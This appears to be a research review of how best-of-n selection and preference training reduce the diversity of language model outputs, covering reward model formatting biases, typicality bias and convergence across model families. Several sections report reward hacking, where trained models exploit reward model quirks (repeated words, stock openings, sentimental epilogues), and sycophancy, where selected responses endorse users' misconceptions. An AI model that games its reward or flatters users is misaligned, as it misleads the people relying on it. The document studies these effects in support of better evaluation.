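Best-of-16 probably could not have produced a collapse this severe. Selection makes any response at most n times as likely, so a pair of near-copies becomes at most n² times as likely, or 256 times at n = 16. If one pair of SFT summaries in 10,000 were near-copies, at most 2.6% of pairs would be near-copies after best-of-16. At n = 1,000 the limit is a factor of a million, which is too loose to rule out any level of collapse.

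Another experiment by Kirk and colleagues suggests that the RLHF collapse came partly from the training process. They trained LLaMA 7B with the KL penalty coefficient β set at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. A larger β should preserve more variety. If reward scores have a standard deviation of about 1, the ideal RLHF target at β = 1 is only 0.5 nats from the SFT model. But increasing β lowered per-prompt diversity and generally made the summaries worse.

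Kirk and colleagues do not explain why the model trained with a strong penalty was less varied than the one trained with a weak penalty, but the strongly penalized model was probably not near its target. Best-of-n involves no training, so whatever went wrong in training would not affect it. The RLHF scores are therefore a poor guide to the per-prompt diversity of best-of-n, even with the same reward model.

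### Why the test on general instructions failed

Kirk and colleagues' inconclusive test on general instructions used models released by AlpacaFarm, an earlier research project. They suspected that their measures were poorly suited to long responses. They also noted that RLHF models tend to write longer responses than the others, which can distort most of the scores.

The SFT model may have contributed to the null result. It was trained on answers written by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions. Its responses could already have shared that model's layouts and stock phrases, leaving less variety for selection or RLHF to remove.

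### Vocabulary at n = 2

The other text measurement comes from *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*. Watermarks are hidden statistical patterns that let software recognise machine-written text. To test whether repairing watermarked output with best-of-n reduced its variety, the paper compared ordinary watermarked output with watermarked output selected by best-of-2, using the type-token ratio over all outputs in an evaluation set. The study's default temperature was 1.

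| Model | Watermark | No selection | Best-of-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gumbel | 0.1000 | 0.1034 | +3.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KGW | 0.1025 | 0.1056 | +3.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | Gumbel | 0.1201 | 0.1132 | −5.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | KGW | 0.1230 | 0.1184 | −3.7% |

The study concludes that selection preserves diversity across a dataset and sometimes increases it. But the ratio fell for one of the two models by more than it rose for the other.

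Changes in length could account for all four results. If vocabulary grows with the square root of length, selected responses that were 6 or 7% shorter would raise the ratio for Llama with the Gumbel watermark by 3.4%, and ones about 13% longer would produce the 5.7% drop for Phi-3-mini. Shifts of this size are plausible because reward models often score responses of some lengths higher than others.

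A standard Gumbel watermark produces the same text every time for a given prompt and seed, so best-of-n would have nothing to choose between. The study therefore added a random draw, which also flattens the model's probabilities. When there are two possible tokens, for example, a probability of 0.9 drops to about 0.82. The Gumbel comparison therefore isolates the effect of selection only if the unselected outputs also came from the modified watermark.

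The study suggests three possible reasons why variety might survive selection. The first is that the watermark's randomness forces different word choices on different prompts, but the same randomness is present without selection, so it cannot explain a rise in variety. The other two, which the experiment did not test, are that choosing among candidates recovers vocabulary lost to the watermark and that better responses use more varied words.

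Even a perfectly controlled version of this test would provide little evidence about large pools. Best-of-2 shifts the distribution by only 0.19 nats and can at most double the share of responses with any given feature. An opening compliment that appears in almost every selected response at n = 1,000 might therefore rise only from 1% to 2% of responses at n = 2.

The type-token ratio would also miss most templates at any n. Suppose responses are 100 words long and the ratio is 0.10. If every response then began with the same five words, the ratio would drop to about 0.0975 under the square-root rule. That 2.5% change is smaller than any in the table, even though every user would see the same opening. If every response became a numbered list, the ratio might not change at all.

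### No sweep over n for text

A short literature search found no study of text generation that varied n and measured the diversity of the selected responses, though it may have missed one. Kirk and colleagues ran the OPT models with n set to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, but reported only reward scores, which rose with n.

Other work measures diversity within the pool. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that on questions with one right answer, best-of-n with a perfect selector benefits from a diverse pool, whereas majority voting converges on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. But the responses selected by best-of-n then all give the same answer, so pool diversity is not evidence that the selected responses are diverse.

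### Image generation up to n = 256

Image researchers have run the missing kind of experiment. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. If this process is deterministic, the starting noise determines the final picture, so trying many starting noises and keeping the highest-scoring picture is best-of-n selection. The scoring model, called a verifier, serves as the reward model.

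Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, measured diversity on selected images from SiT-XL, a model that generates pictures for ImageNet categories such as "Siberian husky" and "volcano". They tried every power of two from 2 to 256 candidates. Each search used CLIP or DINO, two image-recognition models, as the verifier and kept the picture it scored highest for the requested category. The control was the same model without search. Diffusion models have no sampling temperature, but a setting called guidance can narrow their outputs in a similar way. The default setup left guidance off.

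Precision and recall, measured on sets of 50,000 selected pictures, separate quality from variety. Precision is the share of generated pictures that resemble real photographs. Recall is the share of real photographs that resemble some generated picture, so it falls when the generated set covers fewer kinds of husky or volcano. Precision rose and recall fell as the number of candidates grew.

The recall score mixes per-prompt and cross-prompt diversity because it pools about 50 selected images from each of 1,000 categories. The categories were drawn at random regardless of the number of candidates, so the fall in recall must come from the images themselves, probably from less variety within each category.

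Ma and colleagues also tracked the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of image features with those of real photographs and gets worse when variety is lost. FID worsened suddenly, but only after the search passed a certain size, while a measure of how recognisable the pictures were kept improving. A test with only a few candidates could therefore have missed the problem.

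Ma and colleagues blame the verifiers, which score each picture independently of the rest of the set. They call the result "verifier hacking", by analogy with reward hacking. Precision rose, so the pictures were also becoming more realistic by at least one measure. This improvement is hard to separate from verifier hacking, because a set of only typical husky portraits would have high precision and low recall. An image classifier may well give such portraits its highest scores.

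In one variation on the experiment, the search started from a single random noise and repeatedly moved to the best of a few nearby noises. More variety survived because each search stayed near its own starting point. In the other, larger steps let the search range further, and FID began to worsen after about 1,000 runs of the network, which is about as many as ordinary best-of-n needs for 20 candidates.

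In the other variation, the researchers chose each picture by its effect on the FID of the whole set, and FID improved substantially as the search grew. A picture's score depended on which pictures were already in the set, so a tenth husky portrait would score lower than the first. This removes the fixed ranking that makes ordinary best-of-n converge. But the method requires real photographs for comparison, and most text prompts have no equivalent collection of good answers.

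The image results make a similar loss in text plausible but don't indicate its size. A category name allows much more variety in pictures than a Reddit post allows in summaries, so images have more variety to lose. Reward models for text also judge more than whether a response is a clear example of its kind. But they too score responses one at a time, and the formula for how far selection moves a distribution is the same for text and images, which gives 4.5 nats at n = 256.

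Ma and colleagues also searched for pictures with FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model. They ranked candidates by their average rank under three verifiers, then had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash grade the selected pictures. Its originality grade rose from 67.6 without search to 68.5 with 4 candidates, 71.5 with 16 and 75.4 with 64. Gemini graded each picture by itself, so the grade could rise even if the verifiers preferred one striking style and the selected pictures looked much alike.

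Ma and colleagues searched with a narrower verifier, which scored only visual appeal, using enough compute for 96 candidates. The verifier's score rose from 5.79 to 6.38, but selecting for appeal alone slightly reduced fit to the prompt, from 0.71 to 0.69 on a separate measure. Gemini's overall grade still rose, from 84.3 to 86.0. The test used one picture for each of 200 prompts, so it could not show whether repeated searches would return similar pictures.

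*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) likewise reports searches that overfit to a verifier's biases. It compares verifiers at n = 195 on image quality, specifically how accurately the images show colours, shapes, numbers and spatial relations.

The table shows where measurements of the winners' diversity exist. "None found" means that the search turned up no measurement.

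| n | Text, per-prompt | Text, cross-prompt | Images, about 50 winners per category pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None found | Type-token ratio up for Llama-3.1-8B, down for Phi-3-mini (*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*) | Start of a sweep in which recall fell as n grew (Ma and colleagues) |
| 16 | None found | Similar to SFT or higher on two of three measures, LLaMA 7B (Kirk and colleagues) | Same sweep |
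| 64 | None found | Slightly below SFT on all three measures, OPT (Kirk and colleagues) | Same sweep |
| 256 | None found | None found | End of the sweep |
| 1,000 or more | None found | None found | None found |

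## Which structures, phrases and stances reward models favour

Diversity scores miss most templates, so counting particular features is a better way to see how selection changes text. Some researchers give a reward model two versions of a response that differ in one feature and record which scores higher. Others count how often the feature appears in the responses that best-of-n selects, or in the output of a model trained against the reward model. Only counts from the selected responses directly measure what best-of-n returns, and they are the least common of the three kinds of evidence.

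A strong preference between paired texts may have little effect on selection. Suppose bold text adds 0.01 to every score, while the scores of different responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1. The bold version of a response would beat the plain version every time. But if half the candidates used bold text, only about 51% of best-of-1,000 winners would use it.

### Bold text, lists and other formatting

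In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied formatting in paired texts, selected responses and trained models. For the paired test, they collected seven chat models' responses to real user prompts. For each of six features, they took 200 responses that had the feature and made a copy of each without it. If ties count as half a win, a scoring model that ignored the feature would pick the original about half the time, and rarely less than 43% or more than 57% of the time.

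| Scoring model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% | 85% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.25% | 84.75% | 47.75% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |
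| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |

(An affirmative opening is a phrase such as "Sure, here are".)

Six models favoured bold text, but a seventh, Zephyr-Beta, picked the bold version only 37.5% of the time. The six disagreed about almost everything else. Skywork-Critic picked the version with emojis 97% of the time and FsfairX 15% of the time, so selection from the same pool could favour responses with emojis under one model and responses without them under the other.

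OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers trained further to remove several known biases, but formatting bias was not one of them. Its preference for bold text weakened, but its preference for lists grew from 68.5% to 84%.

These preferences may come partly from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues also analysed about 50,000 comparisons in which people chose between responses from two chatbots. Preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of preferred responses and 15.8% of rejected ones. These figures don't isolate the effect of formatting, because better chatbots may also write longer and livelier responses.

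In one example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two correct calculations of a building's shadow and preferred the slightly more rigorous one. When they added bold text to the other answer, GPT-4 preferred that one.

A preference for formatting need not be a mistake, since readers may find bold headings or numbered steps easier to follow. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore compares models' preferences with people's. It exaggerates one feature of a response, such as by adding redundant phrases to a concise answer, and keeps the other meaningful features the same. Across all the features tested, the preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Kirk and colleagues' reward model disagreed with human labels on 24% to 28% of ordinary summary pairs. The higher figure partly reflects the study's design, since the altered pairs target suspected weaknesses.

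*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still treats such preferences as a problem to fix, and the biases it targets include length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. It measures each with a simple count, such as the number of double asterisks for bold text. The same counts would work on best-of-n winners at any n.

### From preference data to selected responses

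A small amount of biased data can give a reward model a formatting preference. Zhang and colleagues started with at most 71,600 preference pairs and deleted every pair that contained bold text or lists. They then added pairs in which only the preferred response had the formatting feature, trained reward models on the mixture and repeated the paired test.

| Biased pairs added | Win rate of bold text | Win rate of lists |
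|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

The 0.70% addition is at most 500 pairs. But all of them favoured the formatted response, and the rest of the data contained no formatted responses to counteract them. Ordinary preference data would include some pairs where the plain response won, so the same number of biased pairs would probably have less effect.

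Zhang and colleagues then used four of these reward models for best-of-n selection. They sampled responses from Llama-3-8B-it, a Meta chat model, at temperature 1, using 805 prompts from one benchmark and about 2,000 from another dataset. The share of selected responses with bold text or lists rose with n under all four reward models, including the one trained without biased pairs. Under the reward model trained to favour both features, the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The paper's text does not give the largest n for these figures.

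This is direct evidence that selection makes layouts more alike, but the change is small for a reward model that picked the bold version in 83% of paired tests. Under the partial-bonus formula given earlier, bold text would appear in roughly 55% to 70% of winners at n = 1,000 if the largest n in the experiment was between 4 and 64. That range assumes that every prompt behaves alike, but some prompts probably get bold text in nearly every response and others in almost none, so selection can change little on those prompts. If only half the prompts had a real mixture of responses with and without bold text, the nine-point overall increase would mean an increase of about 18 points on those prompts.

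Training changed the shares of responses with bold text and lists much more. Zhang and colleagues started with a different Llama model that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This model used bold text in 0.37% of responses and lists in 27%. They trained it with PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected responses without reinforcement learning.

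| Model | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, repeated on new responses | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

In the single round of DPO, the reward model ranked five responses to each prompt, and the language model was trained on the best and worst. Best-of-5 selection can make any response at most five times as likely, so it could have raised bold text from 0.37% to at most 1.9%, whereas training on those comparisons raised it to 4.2%. Repeated DPO raised it to 26.9%, and best-of-n would need an n of at least 73 to match that, even if the reward model ranked every bold response first.

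The trained models' win rate on a benchmark that adjusts for length also rose, from 10.2% to 33.1%, after repeated DPO. But the benchmark's judge is GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text in 89.5% of paired tests. Some of the gain may therefore come from formatting.

Reward models seem able to judge quality without such a strong formatting preference. Zhang and colleagues trained one with separate scores for quality and formatting, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. In paired comparisons, the win rate fell from 89% to 50.5% for bold text and from 92.5% to 53% for lists. Accuracy on a standard benchmark changed little in three categories and rose from 85.1% to 89.7% in reasoning. Deleting all the formatted training pairs was worse, because it discarded 57% of the data and reduced accuracy in every category.

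The benchmark excluded pairs in which only one response had the formatting, so it could not show whether the new reward model judges useful formatting correctly. Zhang and colleagues also did not repeat the best-of-n test with the new model, which would show how much of the rise in bold text and lists came from the formatting preference rather than from better content in the formatted responses.

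### Familiar wording

A separate group, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favour familiar text. They cite psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure, and judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. The group call this preference typicality bias and write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x),$$

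where x is the prompt, y is the response and r_true is its real usefulness. The middle term uses a base model, one without further training on instructions or preferences, to measure how predictable the text is. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward. The last term is noise.

The estimates of α come from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Using 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the study tested whether the more predictable response had the higher helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. These estimates measure a preference in human ratings of paired responses, not a change in selected outputs.

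Equally correct responses can differ in quality. A clear sentence is often more predictable than a muddled one, and an annotator should rate it as more helpful, so part of the estimated bias could be a reasonable preference for clarity.

The size of α is easy to misread because Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured predictability as the average log-probability per token. Reward models usually convert a score difference d into a preference probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), so if α is 0.57, an advantage of one nat per token gives the familiar response a 64% chance of winning. An advantage of 0.1 nats per token gives it only a 51% chance, even though this adds up to 20 nats over a 200-token answer.

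Their prediction for RLHF, however, uses the total log-probability. With a KL penalty β, the ideal trained model becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If two responses are equally useful and one is twice as likely under the base model, it becomes 2^γ times as likely after training. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7 and the ratio is about 100. But α is measured per nat of average log-probability per token. For a 200-token answer, that is only 0.003 per nat of total log-probability, so γ is 1.03 and the ratio is 2.04, barely above the original 2. For a ten-token joke, γ would be about 1.6 and the ratio about 3. The estimate is good evidence that annotators prefer predictable text, but much weaker evidence that this preference causes severe collapse in long answers.

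Their derivation covers RLHF, where a tiny α would have a tiny effect. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so if candidates differed only in familiarity, it would return the most predictable one however small α was.

Real candidates also differ in other ways, which would usually outweigh a small preference for familiarity. If the total log-probability of 200-token answers has a standard deviation of 14 nats, as in the earlier example, and the rest of the score has a standard deviation of 1, then α = 0.57 per nat of average log-probability gives a correlation of about 0.04 between score and log-probability. Winners would average about one nat more predictable than ordinary samples at n = 16, and 1.8 nats at n = 1,000. Total entropy would fall by 2.8 and 7.7 nats, compared with 1.8 and 5.9 without the bias, so the preference for familiarity would add to the narrowing but not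 cause most of it.

Evidence from reward models themselves is mixed. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* found that common words score higher, but this is partly because of their positive meanings. After the study controlled for sentiment, the number of the ten reward models with a significant preference for common words fell from ten to two on one prompt and from eight to five on another, but rose from seven to eight on a prompt that asked for the "worst".

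*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank text from the language model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models do. In ordinary best-of-n, one model generates every candidate, so a uniform bonus for its text cannot change the winner. The bonus could change the winner if it were larger for the candidates most typical of that model. The evidence in *One Bias After Another*, described earlier, is closer to this case.

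Some stock phrases are already common before selection. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) notes that Google's Gemma models often name characters Elara, while other models often use Elias. It describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. If a reward model's scores did not depend on names, best-of-n selection would return characters named Elias about as often as ordinary sampling does.

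A trained chat model may leave little variety for selection. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, five requests for a joke about cars returned the same joke about a flat tire and a fork in the road, so best-of-5 would have had nothing to choose from. The paper proposes asking the model for several responses along with their probabilities, which raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Applied to best-of-n, this would widen the pool, but the reward model would still select the final response.

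### Recurring faults in stories and counselling

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) compiled a more specific list of templates in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a Qwen model to write short stories, using a reward model trained on human preferences between stories. Every five training steps, another language model checked 32 recent responses and their scores for faults that the reward model seemed to reward. Training then penalised those faults.

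Over 200 steps, this produced 15 faults in creative writing, including the following:

| Kind | Fault | How it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inflated length | More than 2,000 words, with extra scenes or epilogues |
| Structure | Sentimental epilogue | Several paragraphs after the resolution restate the theme |
| Structure | Embedded documents | System logs or classified files interrupt the prose |
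| Phrasing | Echoed prompt line | A sentence from the prompt recurs as a refrain |
| Phrasing | Pseudo-profound dialogue | Characters exchange dramatic lines that are circular or contradictory |
| Outlook | Instant conversion | An opponent adopts the hero's worldview within one scene |
| Outlook | Hidden heroism | A twist reveals that the hero's harmful act saved many lives |

The usual diversity measures would miss several of these patterns. An echoed line has different words for every prompt, so vocabulary and embedding scores might show no similarity. A story in which a sceptical king changes his mind after a short speech also shares few words with one in which a sceptical scientist does the same.

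Baldo and colleagues also trained against the reward model without the penalties. The reward kept rising, but the score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and ended at 54.8. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In a similar experiment on clinical counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

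Baldo and colleagues point out that one reply starting with "Okay" is harmless. The problem appears only when most replies start the same way. Their reward model scored each reply separately, so it could not detect repetition across users. When they gave it up to four replies from the same conversation, the reward still rose while quality fell. A reward model used for best-of-n has the same limitation if it scores each candidate without access to the replies other users received.

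All of these changes happened in training, and best-of-n might not reproduce them. Each training step favoured the better-scoring responses in groups of 16, and the next step sampled from the updated model, so a slight preference could compound. Best-of-n always samples from the same model. Suppose one ordinary story in 1,000 contained "galactic". Even if the reward model ranked every such story above all the others, only 1.6% of best-of-16 winners would contain the word. At n = 1,000, the figure would be 63%.

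The list may also contain mistakes. The model that compiled it had instructions to look for faults in high-scoring responses, so it might have listed faults that the reward model didn't cause. For example, one of the 15 faults is garbled text, such as stray Chinese characters mid-sentence, which could come from unstable training. The same model also graded the benchmarks, although two other judges confirmed the decline in counselling quality.

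Correcting known faults did not prevent new ones. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 preference pairs aimed at the counselling faults to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. Training against it again raised the reward while quality eventually fell, and most of the faults were new. A list of faults compiled for one reward model is therefore a poor guide to which templates will spread under another.

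### Agreement with each user

A reward model can favour agreement with the user or favour the same opinion for every user, and these preferences affect diversity differently. Suppose users are evenly split over a new housing development. Whatever the user believes, 40% of the reference model's responses support the development, 40% oppose it and 20% take no side.

If the reward model always ranks agreement first, best-of-16 will repeat the user's view more than 99.9% of the time, so rerunning the same prompt will almost never give a different view. Across users, however, half the responses will support the development and half will oppose it. If the reward model instead ranks neutral responses first, 97% of users will get a neutral answer, and variety will fall across users too.

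In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, which they define as seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a false belief. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from human preference data on 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response people preferred, although its rank varied with the analysis. No single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and the data also favoured truthful responses.

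*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred responses in three preference datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A reward model trained on such data might learn to reward agreement with users who are right, which would make responses better but more alike.

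Sharma and colleagues then measured sycophancy in selected responses. They drew 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, and used the reward model from Claude 2's training to select the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. They tested whether feedback on an argument became kinder when the user claimed to like it, whether a user's guess at the answer to a question changed the accuracy of the response, and whether an analysis of a poem repeated the user's mistake about who wrote it.

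Stronger selection reduced the influence of users' guesses and the repetition of their mistakes, but not as far as it could have. Sharma and colleagues made a second version of the reward model by adding a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers. Selection with this version consistently produced less sycophantic responses, so selection with the original must sometimes have picked a more sycophantic candidate when a less sycophantic one was available.

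Sycophantic feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning against the original reward model, although repetition of mistakes had fallen under best-of-n selection with the same reward model. Differences in the starting models and prompts may explain the discrepancy. Still, a behaviour that becomes less common under best-of-n may become more common in training, or the reverse.

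Sharma and colleagues also compared sycophantic and truthful responses to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored the sycophantic response higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. This comparison was lopsided, because each sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 candidates, selected by another reward model, while a person had written the plain correction without any explanation. When the correction also explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

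Their largest selection test also used n = 4,096, which moves the distribution by about 7.3 nats. They instructed the language model to agree with the user's misconception. Selecting from its responses with the Claude 2 reward model still made them more truthful on average. For the hardest misconceptions, however, about 75% of the selected responses were sycophantic, compared with about 25% under an ideal selector that always preferred a truthful response.

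For roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the pool contained a truthful response, but the reward model chose a sycophantic one. The reward model clearly failed at a large n, since the ideal selector had the same candidates. This does not show that selection caused the sycophancy, because the instruction had already filled the pool with sycophantic responses.

### One opinion for everyone

Sharma and colleagues' tests would not detect an opinion that the reward model favours for every user. Their feedback measure compares responses to users who like an argument with responses to users who dislike it, so a system that praised every argument equally would score zero, even if its responses were almost identical. A reward model that always favoured one side of a political dispute could also score zero.

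Some of the story faults more closely resemble a fixed outlook. When opponents always end up agreeing with the hero and harmful acts always turn out to be noble, users with very different prompts get stories with the same simple moral. But these faults arose in training on fiction, so they are only weak evidence of how a reward model would rank political arguments.

To test for a fixed political or moral preference, researchers could write arguments for opposing positions, match them for length, tone and factual accuracy, and have the reward model score them without any hint of the user's views. If one position consistently scored higher, that would show a preference on paired texts. They could then ask the same question on behalf of users with different opinions, and count the positions among the winning responses at n = 1, 16 and 1,000. If the reward model favours agreement, the winning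 position will depend on the user's opinion, whereas if it favours one position, that position will win more often for all users as n increases.

As with mathematics problems, agreement among the winners would be harmless on questions with one right answer, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

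## Narrowing through training, and how selection compares with it

Best-of-n selection can only return what the reference model samples, while training changes the model's weights and therefore the pool. Once a model has learned to open with a compliment, every later pool will be full of compliments, even if the reward model used for selection does not score them higher.

Training can also move the distribution further from the reference model than selection can. Selection's KL divergence is capped at about log n − 1, or 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. RLHF has no such ceiling, because a KL penalty discourages divergence but doesn't cap it. If the reference model writes a certain response once in a billion samples, training that made it the usual response would move the distribution almost 21 nats. Best-of-n would need a pool of about 2.7 billion samples to move it as far.

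Training has to sample a response before it can reward it, just as selection does, but its small gains compound from step to step.

### Following two model families through training

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the training stage at which narrowing begins. They tested Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, two model families from the Allen Institute for AI, after SFT, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a math problem. For each of 100 open-ended requests, they drew 50 responses at temperature 1 and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. They sampled without selection (n = 1), so the figures describe the pool rather than the responses that best-of-n would select from it.

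| Model | Mean similarity after SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that most of the convergence is in place after SFT, before any preference training, and call the later increases modest. That describes the OLMo models better than the Tülu models. DPO removed 13 to 15% of the remaining diversity (measured as 1 minus similarity) in the OLMo models and about a third in the Tülu models. RLVR changed average similarity by less than 0.01 in every case.

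The requests that drew the most uniform responses after SFT mostly still did so after DPO and RLVR, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between consecutive stages. The later stages made responses more similar in general, rather than mainly for new kinds of request.

These results do not establish whether SFT narrowed the models or whether they were already narrow. Base models continue text and do not reliably answer requests, so Fortier and colleagues tested them separately, on metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same opening, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their metaphors, respectively. Metaphors for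 the other four topics were less uniform, with the most common comparison making up between 16% and 56% of them.

They then fine-tuned the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics. The most common comparison for each of the five topics now made up 39% of metaphors on average, although the training data contained none of those comparisons. In further runs they added a single metaphor per topic:

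- If it used the comparison that was already the most common, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92%.
- If it used the sixth most common one, the share was between 1% and 12%.
- If it used an implausible one, such as time as a sandwich, the model never repeated it.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. Their own results don't quite support the last claim, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. Commercial fine-tuning sets are far larger than theirs and could easily repeat a stock phrase that often.

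The base model's narrowness also depended on the prompt. When given three well-known metaphors as examples, Llama compared time to a river or a thief in 99% of its metaphors. With three less conventional examples, that share fell to 29%, and the remaining metaphors used 26 different comparisons. A base model can apparently write both like a predictable assistant and like a more varied set of authors. Fine-tuning makes the assistant the default, so plain requests get less variety than the base model could produce, even if the favorite metaphors came from pretraining.

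### How similar is unusually similar?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected the 100 requests from real conversations with chatbots for *Artificial Hivemind*. They tested more than 70 models and gave detailed results for 25, again with 50 ordinary samples per request. For 79% of model-request combinations, the average similarity among the samples was above 0.8. Responses from two different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

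For comparison, responses to randomly paired requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too easy to exceed. For example, a description of a phone case and an essay about oxygen share no subject, vocabulary or format. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that, even if two people wrote them independently.

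They proposed a harder baseline, the similarity between responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To measure it, they reanalyzed responses from 43 of the original models in two ways. They clustered the embeddings for 50 requests, and they had a language model label the main idea of each response for 15 requests.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
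|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |

Much of the reported similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. But Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs of responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 similarity, even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the shared question does not explain all of the similarity.

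The baseline is itself limited because it consists entirely of text written by language models. If these models share a writing style, even their different ideas will look alike. Responses by people might differ more, in which case the surviving effect is larger than it appears. Neither study includes human responses for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

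They also counted ideas directly, which avoids having to set a threshold. When asked for a metaphor about time, the original models used a river in 90% of responses, and 15 newer models used one in 80.5% of 750 responses. Responses about time were unusually uniform, however. Across twelve topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the responses that a language model could classify.

Measured against the harder baseline, the two Tülu models had hardly converged after SFT, and most of their convergence came with DPO. Their average similarities after SFT were 0.71 and 0.73, about what a set of entirely different ideas would score. The OLMo models were already well above the baseline after SFT. The two families therefore seem to differ in which training stage narrowed their output most, though the comparison is rough because the baseline pairs mostly come from different models, while the Tülu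 and OLMo pairs come from the same one. Tülu is closer to the pattern Kirk and colleagues found in summaries, where preference training came with a large loss of per-prompt diversity relative to SFT.

### Reward models among equally good answers

Jiang and colleagues also tested how well reward models judge open-ended responses. For each of 50 requests, they had 25 people rate each of 15 responses from 1 to 5. They compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models that rank highly on a standard benchmark. The correlation was weaker than in the full set both among responses that people rated about equally and among responses on which the raters disagreed.

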